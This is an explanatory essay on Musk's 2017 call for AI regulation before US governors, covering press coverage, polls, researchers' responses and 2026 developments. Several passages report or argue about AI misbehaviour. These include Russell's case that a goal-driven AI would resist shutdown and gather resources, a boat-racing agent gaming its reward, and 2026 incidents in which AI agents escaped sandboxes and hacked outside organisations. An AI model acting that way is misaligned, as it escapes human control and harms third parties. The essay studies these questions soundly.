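Musk did not say who should create the agency. In the transcript he speaks only of "the government", which could also mean a state government, since he was addressing more than 30 governors. GeekWire took him to mean the federal government and named the agency the Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration. That reading is sensible because the American regulators he had mentioned as models, the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FAA, were all federal.

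Musk could have asked the governors to lobby Congress for a federal agency, or suggested that their states hire a few experts, study how their own departments used AI, or require AI companies within their borders to report on their work. He did none of this, although he had made a specific request of governors before. The Associated Press began its story by noting that, before he called for AI regulation, Musk had asked some governors to lift the laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly.

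Nobody in the room pressed Musk on it. Sandoval was short of time and took only one more question after Ducey's, from a journalist in the audience who asked about Trump's advisory council. Sandoval then thanked Musk and closed the session.

### Would AI companies leave?

Musk expected companies to threaten to move to China, but he told Ducey that they wouldn't do it. "Has Boeing moved to China?" he asked. He said Boeing was still building aircraft in America, and that the same was true of cars. He argued that companies don't move to countries with lighter regulation unless the regulation at home is "really overbearing", which was not what he was proposing. Higgins, in the Wall Street Journal report *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, says only that Musk doubted companies would leave.

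Hagemann disagreed, arguing that companies would move their research abroad because capital flows easily across borders and AI research is even less tied to one place than most technologies. A researcher can rent computers over the internet from almost anywhere, and computing was getting cheaper. He called this "global innovation arbitrage". Technology Liberation Front, a blog on technology policy, defines the term as the idea that innovators can and increasingly will move to places where the law is friendlier to them.

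Boeing is a weak example for Musk's side of this dispute. An aircraft maker cannot easily move its enormous factories, thousands of trained workers and network of suppliers to another country. It would also gain little by moving, because American safety rules apply to what a company sells in the US, wherever the company builds it. American airlines cannot fly a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it, and foreign carmakers have to meet American safety standards to sell cars in the US.

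A rule about AI research is easier to escape, since it applies only where the research happens. The government could extend its rules to any AI system sold in the United States, and few companies would want to give up American customers. But this would not help with systems that are dangerous before anyone sells them, which Musk seemed to fear most.

Ducey had recently seen a technology company move to his state, Arizona, to avoid regulation. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that Uber put its self-driving test cars on a truck to Phoenix in December 2016, one day after it had to shut down its San Francisco programme. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Ducey blamed California's "over-regulation" and said that "California may not want you, but we do". Uber moved only a test programme and said it remained fully committed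 to California. Still, this is a better guide than Boeing to what might happen if a single state regulated AI, because the cars, like AI research, were easy to move.

In a more recent case, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Outlook Business put the funding at risk at about $19 billion. OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to move, and the dispute ended in an agreement with the state, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI negotiated and did not leave, even with that much money at stake, but this is only indirect evidence because the dispute was about its corporate structure and not about a safety rule on research.

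The Chinese start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, did leave its country. In July 2025 it announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, Fortune (2026) reports. It wanted foreign investors and customers while the United States and China were tightening their restrictions on technology, according to Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*. In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus.

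In April 2026 China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). eNCA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that by August Manus was separating from Meta and preparing to operate independently again. The case supports Hagemann's claim that an AI company can move to another country quickly. It also suggests that moving may not free the company from the government it left, at least if that government is as determined as China's.

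Hagemann's argument about cheap computing has weakened since 2017. Companies now train the most capable models in data centres that cost billions of dollars and need scarce chips and huge amounts of electricity. AI companies have become more like Boeing in this respect, because they can build their next data centre abroad but can't move an existing one.

Governments could also discourage companies from moving by agreeing on similar rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments face a trade-off between arbitrage, where companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, where rules split into many incompatible sets. He expects pressure for common rules among groups of countries with similar interests, but thinks differing interests between countries and the high stakes will make agreement difficult. The same trade-off would arise among American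 states if each acted on Musk's warning separately.

Hagemann and Musk were also partly arguing about different proposals. Hagemann opposed "strict, preemptive regulations", while Musk had told Ducey that he wanted an agency to find out what was going on. Hardly any company would move abroad to avoid answering an agency's questions, since moving would cost far more. Musk accepted that companies do leave, but only when regulation is "really overbearing". A company that had to pause while its foreign rivals continued might well see the requirement that way.

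## How did the press report the speech, and what did the public take from it?

Most people who heard about Musk's warning probably learned of it from the news, and what they thought he had asked for would have depended on which story they read. The table compares eight reports from the first few days: the Associated Press wire story and reports from National Public Radio (NPR), Fortune (Morris), the Wall Street Journal (Higgins, 2017, *Elon Musk Warns Nation's Governors of Looming AI Threat, Calls for Regulations*), Axios (a summary), The Register (*AI bots will kill us all!*, 2017), the online magazine Inverse, and the Nevada Independent (Rindels).

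| Outlet | What led the story | Main words quoted on AI | Governors' doubts | Advice to learn about AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | The call to regulate AI, then Tesla's trouble with dealership laws | "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" | Two governors "pressed" him for specifics | Yes, but no agency |
| NPR | AI as an "existential threat" | "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" | Yes, without names | Yes, but no agency |
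| Fortune (Morris) | AI as the "greatest risk", and a call for "swift and decisive" intervention | The call for a pause | No | No |
| Wall Street Journal (Higgins) | The warning, and a new regulatory body | "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization" | Yes, quoting Ducey | Yes, through an agency |
| Axios | Cars without steering wheels | "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization" | No | No |
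| The Register | Musk warning about AI yet again | Robots killing people in the street | No | No |
| Inverse | Musk silencing the room | "fundamental risk", and robots in the street | No, only Hickenlooper's question | Yes, but no agency |
| Nevada Independent (Rindels) | Self-driving cars | Robots in the street | Ducey's doubt became a question about "rogue robots" | Yes, but no agency |

Five of the eight accounts, more than one might expect, reported in some form Musk's modest request that government learn about AI first, although only Higgins said that he wanted a new agency to do it. Musk had also asked for regulators to make companies pause. Morris, Inverse and Rindels quoted that part, while the Associated Press, NPR and Higgins did not. So someone who read the Associated Press story would have thought Musk wanted officials to understand AI better, while someone who read Fortune would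 have thought he wanted them to stop companies until their AI was safe.

Morris's report for Fortune left out Musk's advice that governments study AI, which caused some confusion later. On 4 August Korosec wrote in the same magazine that Musk had added "a dose of pragmatism" to his usual warnings by recommending such study, but Musk had told Hickenlooper and Ducey much the same thing three weeks earlier.

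The press reported the governors' doubts less fully. Higgins quoted Ducey's objection to regulating so early, and NPR mentioned scepticism from "some politicians". The Associated Press named Ducey and Hickenlooper but made them sound as if they were asking for instructions. None of the eight reports seems to include the best objection anyone raised in the room, Ducey's comparison with natural gas.

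Haste may explain part of this. Morris's story went up at 4:25 that Saturday afternoon and covers the session quite well, but it leaves out Ducey, the last governor to speak. Higgins published about an hour later and included him. The Rose Law Group Reporter, an Arizona site, then reprinted Higgins's text under a new headline about Ducey's question, so Arizonans could read it as a story about their governor's doubts.

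Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with AI. Axios reported that about 100 square miles of solar panels could power the United States, but in The Singju Post's transcript, Musk says a hundred miles by a hundred miles, which is 10,000 square miles. Rindels wrote that the Saturday session took place on a Friday. Errors like these suggest that reporters were working quickly rather than that they were hostile to Musk's views on AI.

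The stories also gave readers different reasons to believe or doubt Musk. Morris found it striking that Musk, sometimes associated with an anti-regulation ideology, was asking for regulation. NPR repeated critics' suggestion, reported earlier by Maureen Dowd in Vanity Fair, that Musk cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand". The Register listed nuclear war, flu pandemics and meteor strikes, and remarked that Musk wanted people to worry more about algorithms.

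### A small part of the hour

AI got a much larger share of the coverage than of the session. Morris noted that AI took up only a small part of the hour-long exchange, and GeekWire called Tesla and self-driving cars "Topic A". Axios came closest to reflecting the session's balance of topics. Its summary put AI below energy, and its short items that day covered Musk's remarks about Trump and cars but did not mention AI.

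Editors had good reason to lead with AI, since a famous businessman's claim that civilization is in danger is bigger news than his views on other subjects he discussed, such as solar panels on car roofs. But a reader could easily have thought that Musk went to Providence to give a speech about AI and that the governors spent the afternoon discussing it. CleanTechnica's *Musk Warns Governors About Homicidal Robots & Other AI Dangers* (2017) says that the governors "peppered him with questions" about how to regulate AI, but only two of the seven who spoke had asked about it.

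### Robots in the street

Journalists misread Musk's line about killer robots more often than any other. He said that "until people see robots going down the street killing people" they would not know how to react, because the danger "seems so ethereal". He was explaining that his warnings had not worked because people do not react to dangers they cannot picture. The AI that worried him most would run on computer networks and have no physical body.

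Most of the larger outlets, including the Associated Press, Fortune, the Wall Street Journal and Axios, avoided the problem by leaving the line out. NPR ended its quotation just before it, at "I keep sounding the alarm bell". The Register and Inverse quoted the whole sentence, including Musk's reason. The Register still put killer bots in its headline, though it went on, "Or at least may seriously inconvenience humans".

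Rindels wrote that Musk worried less about robots taking people's jobs than about "robots taking their lives". Her version of the quotation omits his words about the alarm bell and puts his remark about seeming ethereal in a separate sentence, without the "because", which makes the quotation sound like a forecast.

Some technology and science sites went further. CleanTechnica reported that Musk feared "homicidal robots" would roam the world's cities. Live Science's *Regulate AI Before Robots Start 'Killing People'* (2017) quotes the sentence correctly, but its headline presents it as a deadline. eTeknix's *Regulate AI Before it's Too Late* explains that "before it's too late" meant before robots were killing people in the street. It adds that these were "actual words he used", which is true, but he used them to make a different point.

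CleanTechnica and eTeknix both credited Recode, a technology news site, so their writers may have worked from the quotations Recode chose rather than the video. On 18 July, Recode's policy editor, Tony Romm, discussed the warning for more than five minutes on public radio, in WBUR's *Artificial Intelligence Is A 'Fundamental Risk' To Human Civilization* (2017).

Musk was partly to blame for the misreading. "Until people see" does suggest that people might see killer robots one day, and he used a very vivid image to complain that the danger was hard to imagine. GeekWire got this right under the same pressure. It quoted the line and then told readers that, according to Musk, it wouldn't take killer robots on the streets for AI to pose a threat.

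The misreading matters because it reverses Musk's argument for acting early. Musk thought there might be nothing to see until it was too late, whereas if the danger is robots in the street, everybody will see it coming and a government can reasonably wait until somebody builds one. A reader expecting robots would also have found it hard to understand why he wanted officials to look inside software companies.

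### Musk as a source on AI

Two academic studies from the following year or so help explain why a car-maker's views on AI got so much attention, though neither measured the effect of the Providence speech.

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets in *An Industry-Led Debate*, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. According to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, 12% of the articles mentioned Musk, which is a lot for one person. But some of these mentions may have been passing references, and some of the articles may have been about his cars.

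Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior people. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government sources.

Musk's warning fits this pattern in that a chief executive supplied the story, but its message was an exception. Brennen and colleagues found that coverage tended to present AI as a solution to public problems and as a private commercial matter, which left little role for public action. Musk presented AI as a danger and asked government to act. If journalists routinely turn to executives for stories about AI, an executive may be best placed to get a call for regulation into the news, and a professor with the same message might have received less coverage.

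Galanos (2018), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, was more worried about who was speaking. He compiled a chronology of public warnings from 2014 to 2018 that AI was an existential threat. Many came from people he calls "expanding experts", who have undeniable expertise in another field but questionable knowledge of AI. He traced their statements into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He concluded that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended that policymakers bring them in.

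A chronology like this can show that officials took up a celebrity's warning, but it can't show what they would have written without it, since they might have got the same idea from Bostrom's book or from one another. Galanos's complaint also fits Musk slightly less well, because he co-founded OpenAI and probably knew more about AI than most of the famous people who commented on it. But it applies quite well to Providence, where the governors questioned Musk about AI with no researcher on stage to correct or support him. Some reporters did look for one afterwards, and Live Science mentioned a computer scientist who considered robot overlords pure science fiction.

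### What the polls can tell us

Most Americans said they wanted AI regulation even before Musk spoke. On 11 April 2017, three months before the session, the polling company Morning Consult released a survey that asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI. Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation*, reported that 71% supported national regulation and 67% supported international regulation. Support for national regulation was similar among Republicans (74%) and Democrats (73%) but lower among independents (62%).

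Half of the respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. So when Musk told the governors that people did not "fully appreciate" the danger, many Americans were already willing to tell a pollster they agreed with him about it.

Their agreement may not have meant much. In the same poll, nearly half said they had seen, read or heard little or nothing about AI (21% said nothing at all and 27% said not much). People also tend to agree with a statement when a pollster reads it to them, and this one came with no other threats for comparison. In addition, 31% said the possibility that robots could cause mass unemployment made them more likely to support AI research. Some may have welcomed the prospect of not working, but some were probably not paying close attention.

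Scherer, who writes about AI and the law, thought that support for regulation was broad but not deep. Only 37% strongly supported national rules, which he considered too few to make AI a campaign issue soon, though just 4% strongly opposed them. He also thought a major book, documentary or news story could quickly turn undecided people into strong supporters. He had in mind Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book about dangerous cars, which helped bring the American car industry under federal safety rules within about a year.

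Musk's warning was a big news story, roughly like Ralph Nader's warning about unsafe cars. But Nader had an advantage because he was writing about cars that had already killed people and that readers could see in their driveways, while Musk was asking people to worry about something that had not happened.

The April poll was taken before the speech, so it can't show that Musk's remarks in Providence frightened anyone, though it could reflect the warnings that he and others had been giving since 2014. Hagemann, writing six days after the session, cited the poll alongside Musk's warning as a sign of "AI techno-panic" but didn't give its date, which makes it easy to mistake the poll for a reaction to the speech.

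Nobody seems to have measured the speech's effect on public opinion, which would have required asking the same poll question shortly before and shortly after it, and ideally asking people whether they had heard about it. The closest evidence is another Morning Consult poll, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017), a business lobby, published in October. More than half of the respondents said they knew "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI, compared with 48% who had heard that little in April. This hardly suggests that the summer's headlines taught the public much, but the two polls may have worded the question differently, and chance alone can move a result from a sample of 2,200 by about two percentage points.

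Later surveys are even harder to compare. *General attitudes toward AI*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, found that 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. A 2017 Morning Consult poll had found 51% in favour of continuing AI research and 31% against. Opposition looks lower in the GovAI survey, whereas one would expect it to be higher if Musk had scared people. But support is lower too, probably because GovAI let people say that they neither supported nor opposed AI, and 28% did.

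## How did AI researchers and company leaders respond?

Most of the AI specialists reporters quoted in the week after the speech thought Musk was wrong, but they gave different and sometimes contradictory reasons. One professor said AI needed no new regulator, while another said government should start regulating it immediately.

### Too early to worry

Two days after the session, three leading roboticists dismissed Musk's warning at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They considered AI to be at a very early stage, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said his real worry was people needlessly stoking fears of a dystopian future. Tye Brady, the chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, said that "we will always be in charge of our technology".

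Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that Musk was wrong to judge machines' abilities the way people judge each other's. When people see somebody do a task well, they can usually guess what else that person can do. Brooks, as quoted in a thread on a Tesla owners' forum, *FSD very far away due to regulations?*, said this doesn't work for machines. A person who could beat the world's best Go player could also teach a child the rules, but AlphaGo could not. Brooks later told the writer Martin Ford that he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving any time soon, because nobody had built anything "anywhere near as good as an insect".

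This is a good reply to Musk's use of AlphaGo as evidence. But Brooks also thought that people who work on AI have a better sense of how long things take, and AlphaGo counts against this. Metz reports that two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, said such a machine was unlikely to exist.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called Musk's remarks alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He said he had recently surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, and most of them thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. He therefore thought the problem did not need immediate attention, and he expected researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then.

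*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports a survey of 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists, who were asked when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The AI researchers' median answers were 2035 for a 10% chance, 2061 for a 50% chance and 2109 for a 90% chance. The 50% date was 44 years away, which is close enough to 50. But the 10% date was only 18 years away, and Walsh did not mention that when he told the public not to worry yet.

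Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a reason to begin work on AI risk early even if the long timelines are right. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argued in 2019 that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start working on a solution.

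The comparison makes the case for Musk's side look a little stronger than it is. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, so engineers could start work on the right problem, but in 2017 nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like or how anyone would build it. Russell's argument therefore supports funding research early more than writing rules early.

### Harms that had already arrived

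Several critics thought Musk was frightening people about the wrong things. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told Discover that Musk's "obsession" with extinction was a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Martin Ford, who had written a book about robots and unemployment, called Musk's concerns legitimate but put the danger at least 30 to 50 years away. He was more worried about lost jobs, privacy, cybercrime, cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, all of which were possible with existing technology. Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, thought the greater immediate risk was that companies would put growth and shareholder value above people and the environment.

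They disagreed about what to do. Ford opposed regulating or restricting AI immediately, partly because America was competing with China. Etzioni said that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He considered disobedient AI to be science fiction, but he proposed research on "AI guardians", AI systems that would check whether other AI systems were obeying the law.

Walsh called Musk alarmist but agreed that government should start regulating AI now. He wanted rules for the "stupid AI we have today", by which he meant biased algorithms, weapons that choose whom to kill, companies' collection of personal and medical data, and the distortion of political debate online. He also shared Musk's view that companies were racing, complained that the race between the technology giants was winner-takes-all, and doubted that they could regulate themselves.

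The word "distraction" implies that worrying about one danger leaves less attention for another. That can happen. Musk had part of one afternoon with the governors, and his longest example was about an imaginary AI that starts a war. He said nothing about biased algorithms. But an agency with the power to investigate AI companies could have looked at both bias and catastrophic risks with some of the same staff. The objection is strongest as advice to a governor, because a state legislature could pass a privacy law in its next session, while nobody had told legislators what a law about superintelligence would contain.

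### Does AI create a new kind of danger?

Google researcher François Chollet wrote on Twitter that AI made a few existing threats worse but that it was unclear whether it created any new ones, as Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* reported. Much of what Musk had described to the governors fits this view, because people were already faking news and hacking computers. Fei-Fei Li, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, made a related point to Discover, saying that machines have no independent values, only human ones.

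LeCun told NPR that the desire to dominate others is linked to testosterone rather than intelligence, and that AI systems won't have testosterone. If he is right, people who fear a robot takeover are mistakenly attributing a human desire for power to machines.

Russell answers that a machine could resist people without wanting to dominate anyone. Suppose engineers give a very capable machine some goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. The machine will fail if somebody switches it off. If it can foresee that, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a fear of death. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and money, because they would help with the calculation. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons.

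Brooks thought this was impossible, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agreed that it might understand, but said that, like Musk's trading AI, it would have no reason to stop if its goal did not take those problems into account. He pointed out that making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to drive to addresses divisible by 17.

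OpenAI had already produced a harmless example by training a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarding it for points. According to Metz, the system won points by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats, though nobody had designed it to ram them.

Russell's argument is a good reply to LeCun because it doesn't depend on the motive that LeCun said machines would lack. But it applies only to a system that pursues a fixed goal very competently and can foresee how people will respond, and no such system existed in 2017. It also doesn't prove that engineers would fail to build in adequate limits. Russell thought they could succeed if they stopped building machines around fixed goals.

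### The wrong messenger

Some replies were about Musk himself. "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," Brooks told the audience at MIT. He added that none of the people who warned of an existential threat from AI worked in AI.

The remark about Tesla was fair. A driver had died in Florida in May 2016 while using the company's automated driving system, and Musk had not suggested to the governors that a new AI regulator could start with Tesla's cars. But the remark supports regulating AI sooner, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was too primitive to worry about.

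Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University professor who was president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Inverse that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate. He said he couldn't object to a small set of people thinking about superintelligence, however far-fetched it was, and cited the White House's 2016 report on AI as a better guide. A true warning can still get too much attention, so his objection would have some force even if Musk were right about the danger, but less if Musk were right about how soon governments had to act.

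Brooks was wrong that only outsiders worried about AI. Russell listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, three of the field's founders, among those who had raised concerns. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

### Zuckerberg's barbecue

The most famous reply came from Mark Zuckerberg, who was answering questions live on Facebook on 23 July, eight days after the speech. According to The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI is ‘limited’* (2017), one viewer had seen a recent interview in which Musk named AI as his biggest fear for the future.

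Zuckerberg said he was really optimistic about AI and did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he called "pretty irresponsible". eTeknix's *Musk* also quotes him as finding it "really questionable" to argue for slowing AI down, because that meant arguing against safer cars. He did not name Musk in his answer.

Musk replied on Twitter early on Tuesday 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, covered the exchange like a boxing match. Later that day Zuckerberg repeated his optimism and mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017).

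Neither man addressed what the other had said. Musk's tweet was about Zuckerberg's competence, and an award for computer vision is not evidence about whether AI might one day be dangerous. Zuckerberg's one real argument was that slower AI development would lead to deaths that safer cars and better diagnosis could prevent. This applied to Musk's proposed pause, but not to an agency that only gathered information.

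Russell thought Zuckerberg had the argument backwards. Engineers who work on nuclear safety are not against electricity, and a technology may never deliver its benefits if accidents frighten people badly enough. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima deprived the nuclear industry of much of its growth. In the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Zuckerberg could have replied, though, that nuclear power also shows how too much fear can hold back a useful technology.

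Musk seemed to be answering these critics on Tesla's earnings call on 2 August. Korosec says he was trying to "dial things back a bit" after criticism from Zuckerberg and roboticists. Musk said he saw "great benefits to AI" and only wanted to make sure that they really were benefits and that "we don't do something really dumb". He asked only that government understand AI before deciding on rules, and left out the pause, the part of his proposal to which Zuckerberg's argument applied.

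### What researchers thought as a group

These replies gave the impression that AI experts were united against Musk, and Etzioni thought they were. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, he said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument".

Metz reported a wider range of views that year. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He said the threat had not arrived and researchers should use the calm to prepare for "when things get serious in the decades to come". Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, said AI systems were very powerful and "we cannot understand their impact". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed research on AI governance at Oxford, said people could now discuss the risks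 without seeming lost in science fiction.

Researchers had already answered a survey before Musk spoke, and it is a better guide to their views than a handful of quotations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey, which went out in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so researchers worried about AI had no special reason to answer.

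The survey included part of Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous and asked whether the problem it described was important. Eleven percent said the problem was not real, and 19% said it was real but not important. The other 70% called it at least moderately important, including 5% who placed it among the most important problems in the field. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.

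Respondents also estimated how human-level AI would turn out for humanity in the long run. The median researcher gave a 45% chance to a good or extremely good outcome and a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. Musk had given the governors no probability, but these researchers, who worked on the technology, did estimate one. A 5% chance is far from a prediction of doom, but it would be an unacceptable risk of collapse for a dam.

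However, 63% thought that working on Russell's problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. So Etzioni was wrong to call concern about advanced AI a fringe view, but right that few of his colleagues wanted to make it a priority yet. The typical machine-learning researcher in 2016 seems to have thought that Musk's concern was reasonable but less urgent than he claimed.

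Etzioni had done his own survey in 2016, asking fellows of the association that Kambhampati led when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, nobody should worry about climate change either.

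### The timelines in 2026

Some evidence is now available to test the researchers' forecasts. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a notoriously hard American mathematics contest, in about 34 years. They expected AI to routinely prove publishable theorems by itself, including choosing which theorems to prove, in about 43 years, or around 2059.

In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is debatable whether this met the last part of the survey's description, because people had chosen the problem, but the forecast was wrong by decades. The researchers expected their own occupation to last the longest of the four in the survey, at 80 years or more, yet AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.

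Forecasts of AI that can do nearly everything have changed much less, as this table shows.

| Survey | Date of answers | What AI has to do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | About 2060 |
| Walsh, AI researchers | Early 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
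| Walsh, readers of a news site | Early 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2039 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI researchers | 2019 | Reach human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beat top professionals at almost all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave only an 80% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2100. Accounting for that moves the year with an even chance from 2050 to about 2057, which is close to what researchers said in 2016. The definitions differ, since the 2026 question leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat the best tenth of professionals. Even so, experts have not abandoned the long timelines of 2017.

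But the experts in this panel have also underestimated the pace of AI progress on questions that have since been settled. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI did so within a year, with the Riemann hypothesis. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

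Full-time AI forecasters have also changed their predictions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters of rapid progress, moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025, then moved them earlier during 2026.

The critics of 2017 were right that superintelligence was not about to arrive. More than nine years later it still has not, and the fellows in Etzioni's survey who ruled it out for the next ten years have not been proved wrong so far. But the conclusion that there was therefore plenty of time has proved wrong. Walsh expected researchers to have safeguards ready when they were needed, but in September 2026 Amodei was asking for a slower pace because the safeguards were not ready.

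### Who worries now

Some leading AI researchers fear the technology, contrary to the claim that people who work on AI do not. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the research behind modern AI. He is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Hinton joined calls for a slowdown in September 2026, according to Wood (2026) in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already made such calls. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, goes much further than Musk did in Providence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die"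 because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

Concern seems to extend beyond these prominent people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2016, by contrast, most researchers did not think the problem deserved more of their own time.

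Zuckerberg's position has also changed, though he has not adopted Musk's. In July 2025 he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight" and would "raise novel safety concerns". He still opposes a coordinated slowdown. His 2017 argument that delaying AI would delay its benefits has not been refuted and has probably become stronger, because AI can now do more good and a pause would therefore hold back more.

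None of this proves that the worried researchers are right. Hinton says that experts are guessing at the odds, and Irving's 50% is ten times the 2016 median, but the evidence for it is not proportionally stronger. Company leaders may also have commercial reasons to describe their products as immensely powerful, although LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, calls their warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

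### Did AI turn out to be a new kind of threat?

Disclosures in 2026 have cast doubt on Brady's assurance that people would always be in charge of their technology. The OpenAI agents that attacked outsiders broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Days after OpenAI disclosed this in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three other organisations, and Meta reported a similar case in August. People regained control each time. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the safeguards before the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

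LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments in which companies test AI, and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He may be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-ins. But his explanation is close to Russell's warning, because the agents had no wish to dominate anyone and attacked strangers' computers while pursuing goals that people had given them.

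LeCun's point about motives still holds, but it is no longer very reassuring. People still disagree about whether engineers can keep building good enough sandboxes as the systems inside them improve. In Seoul in October, LeCun said that AI was not clever enough to control humanity and that with proper safety standards it would be safer to develop than a jet aircraft, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said that AI merely replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, since an AI needs software skills to get out of a sandbox.

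Chollet's doubt about new threats is harder to settle. Human hackers often break into companies, so the incidents of 2026 could count as a familiar crime with a new kind of perpetrator. But existing law and policing assume that somebody intends a crime, and nobody intended one in these incidents.

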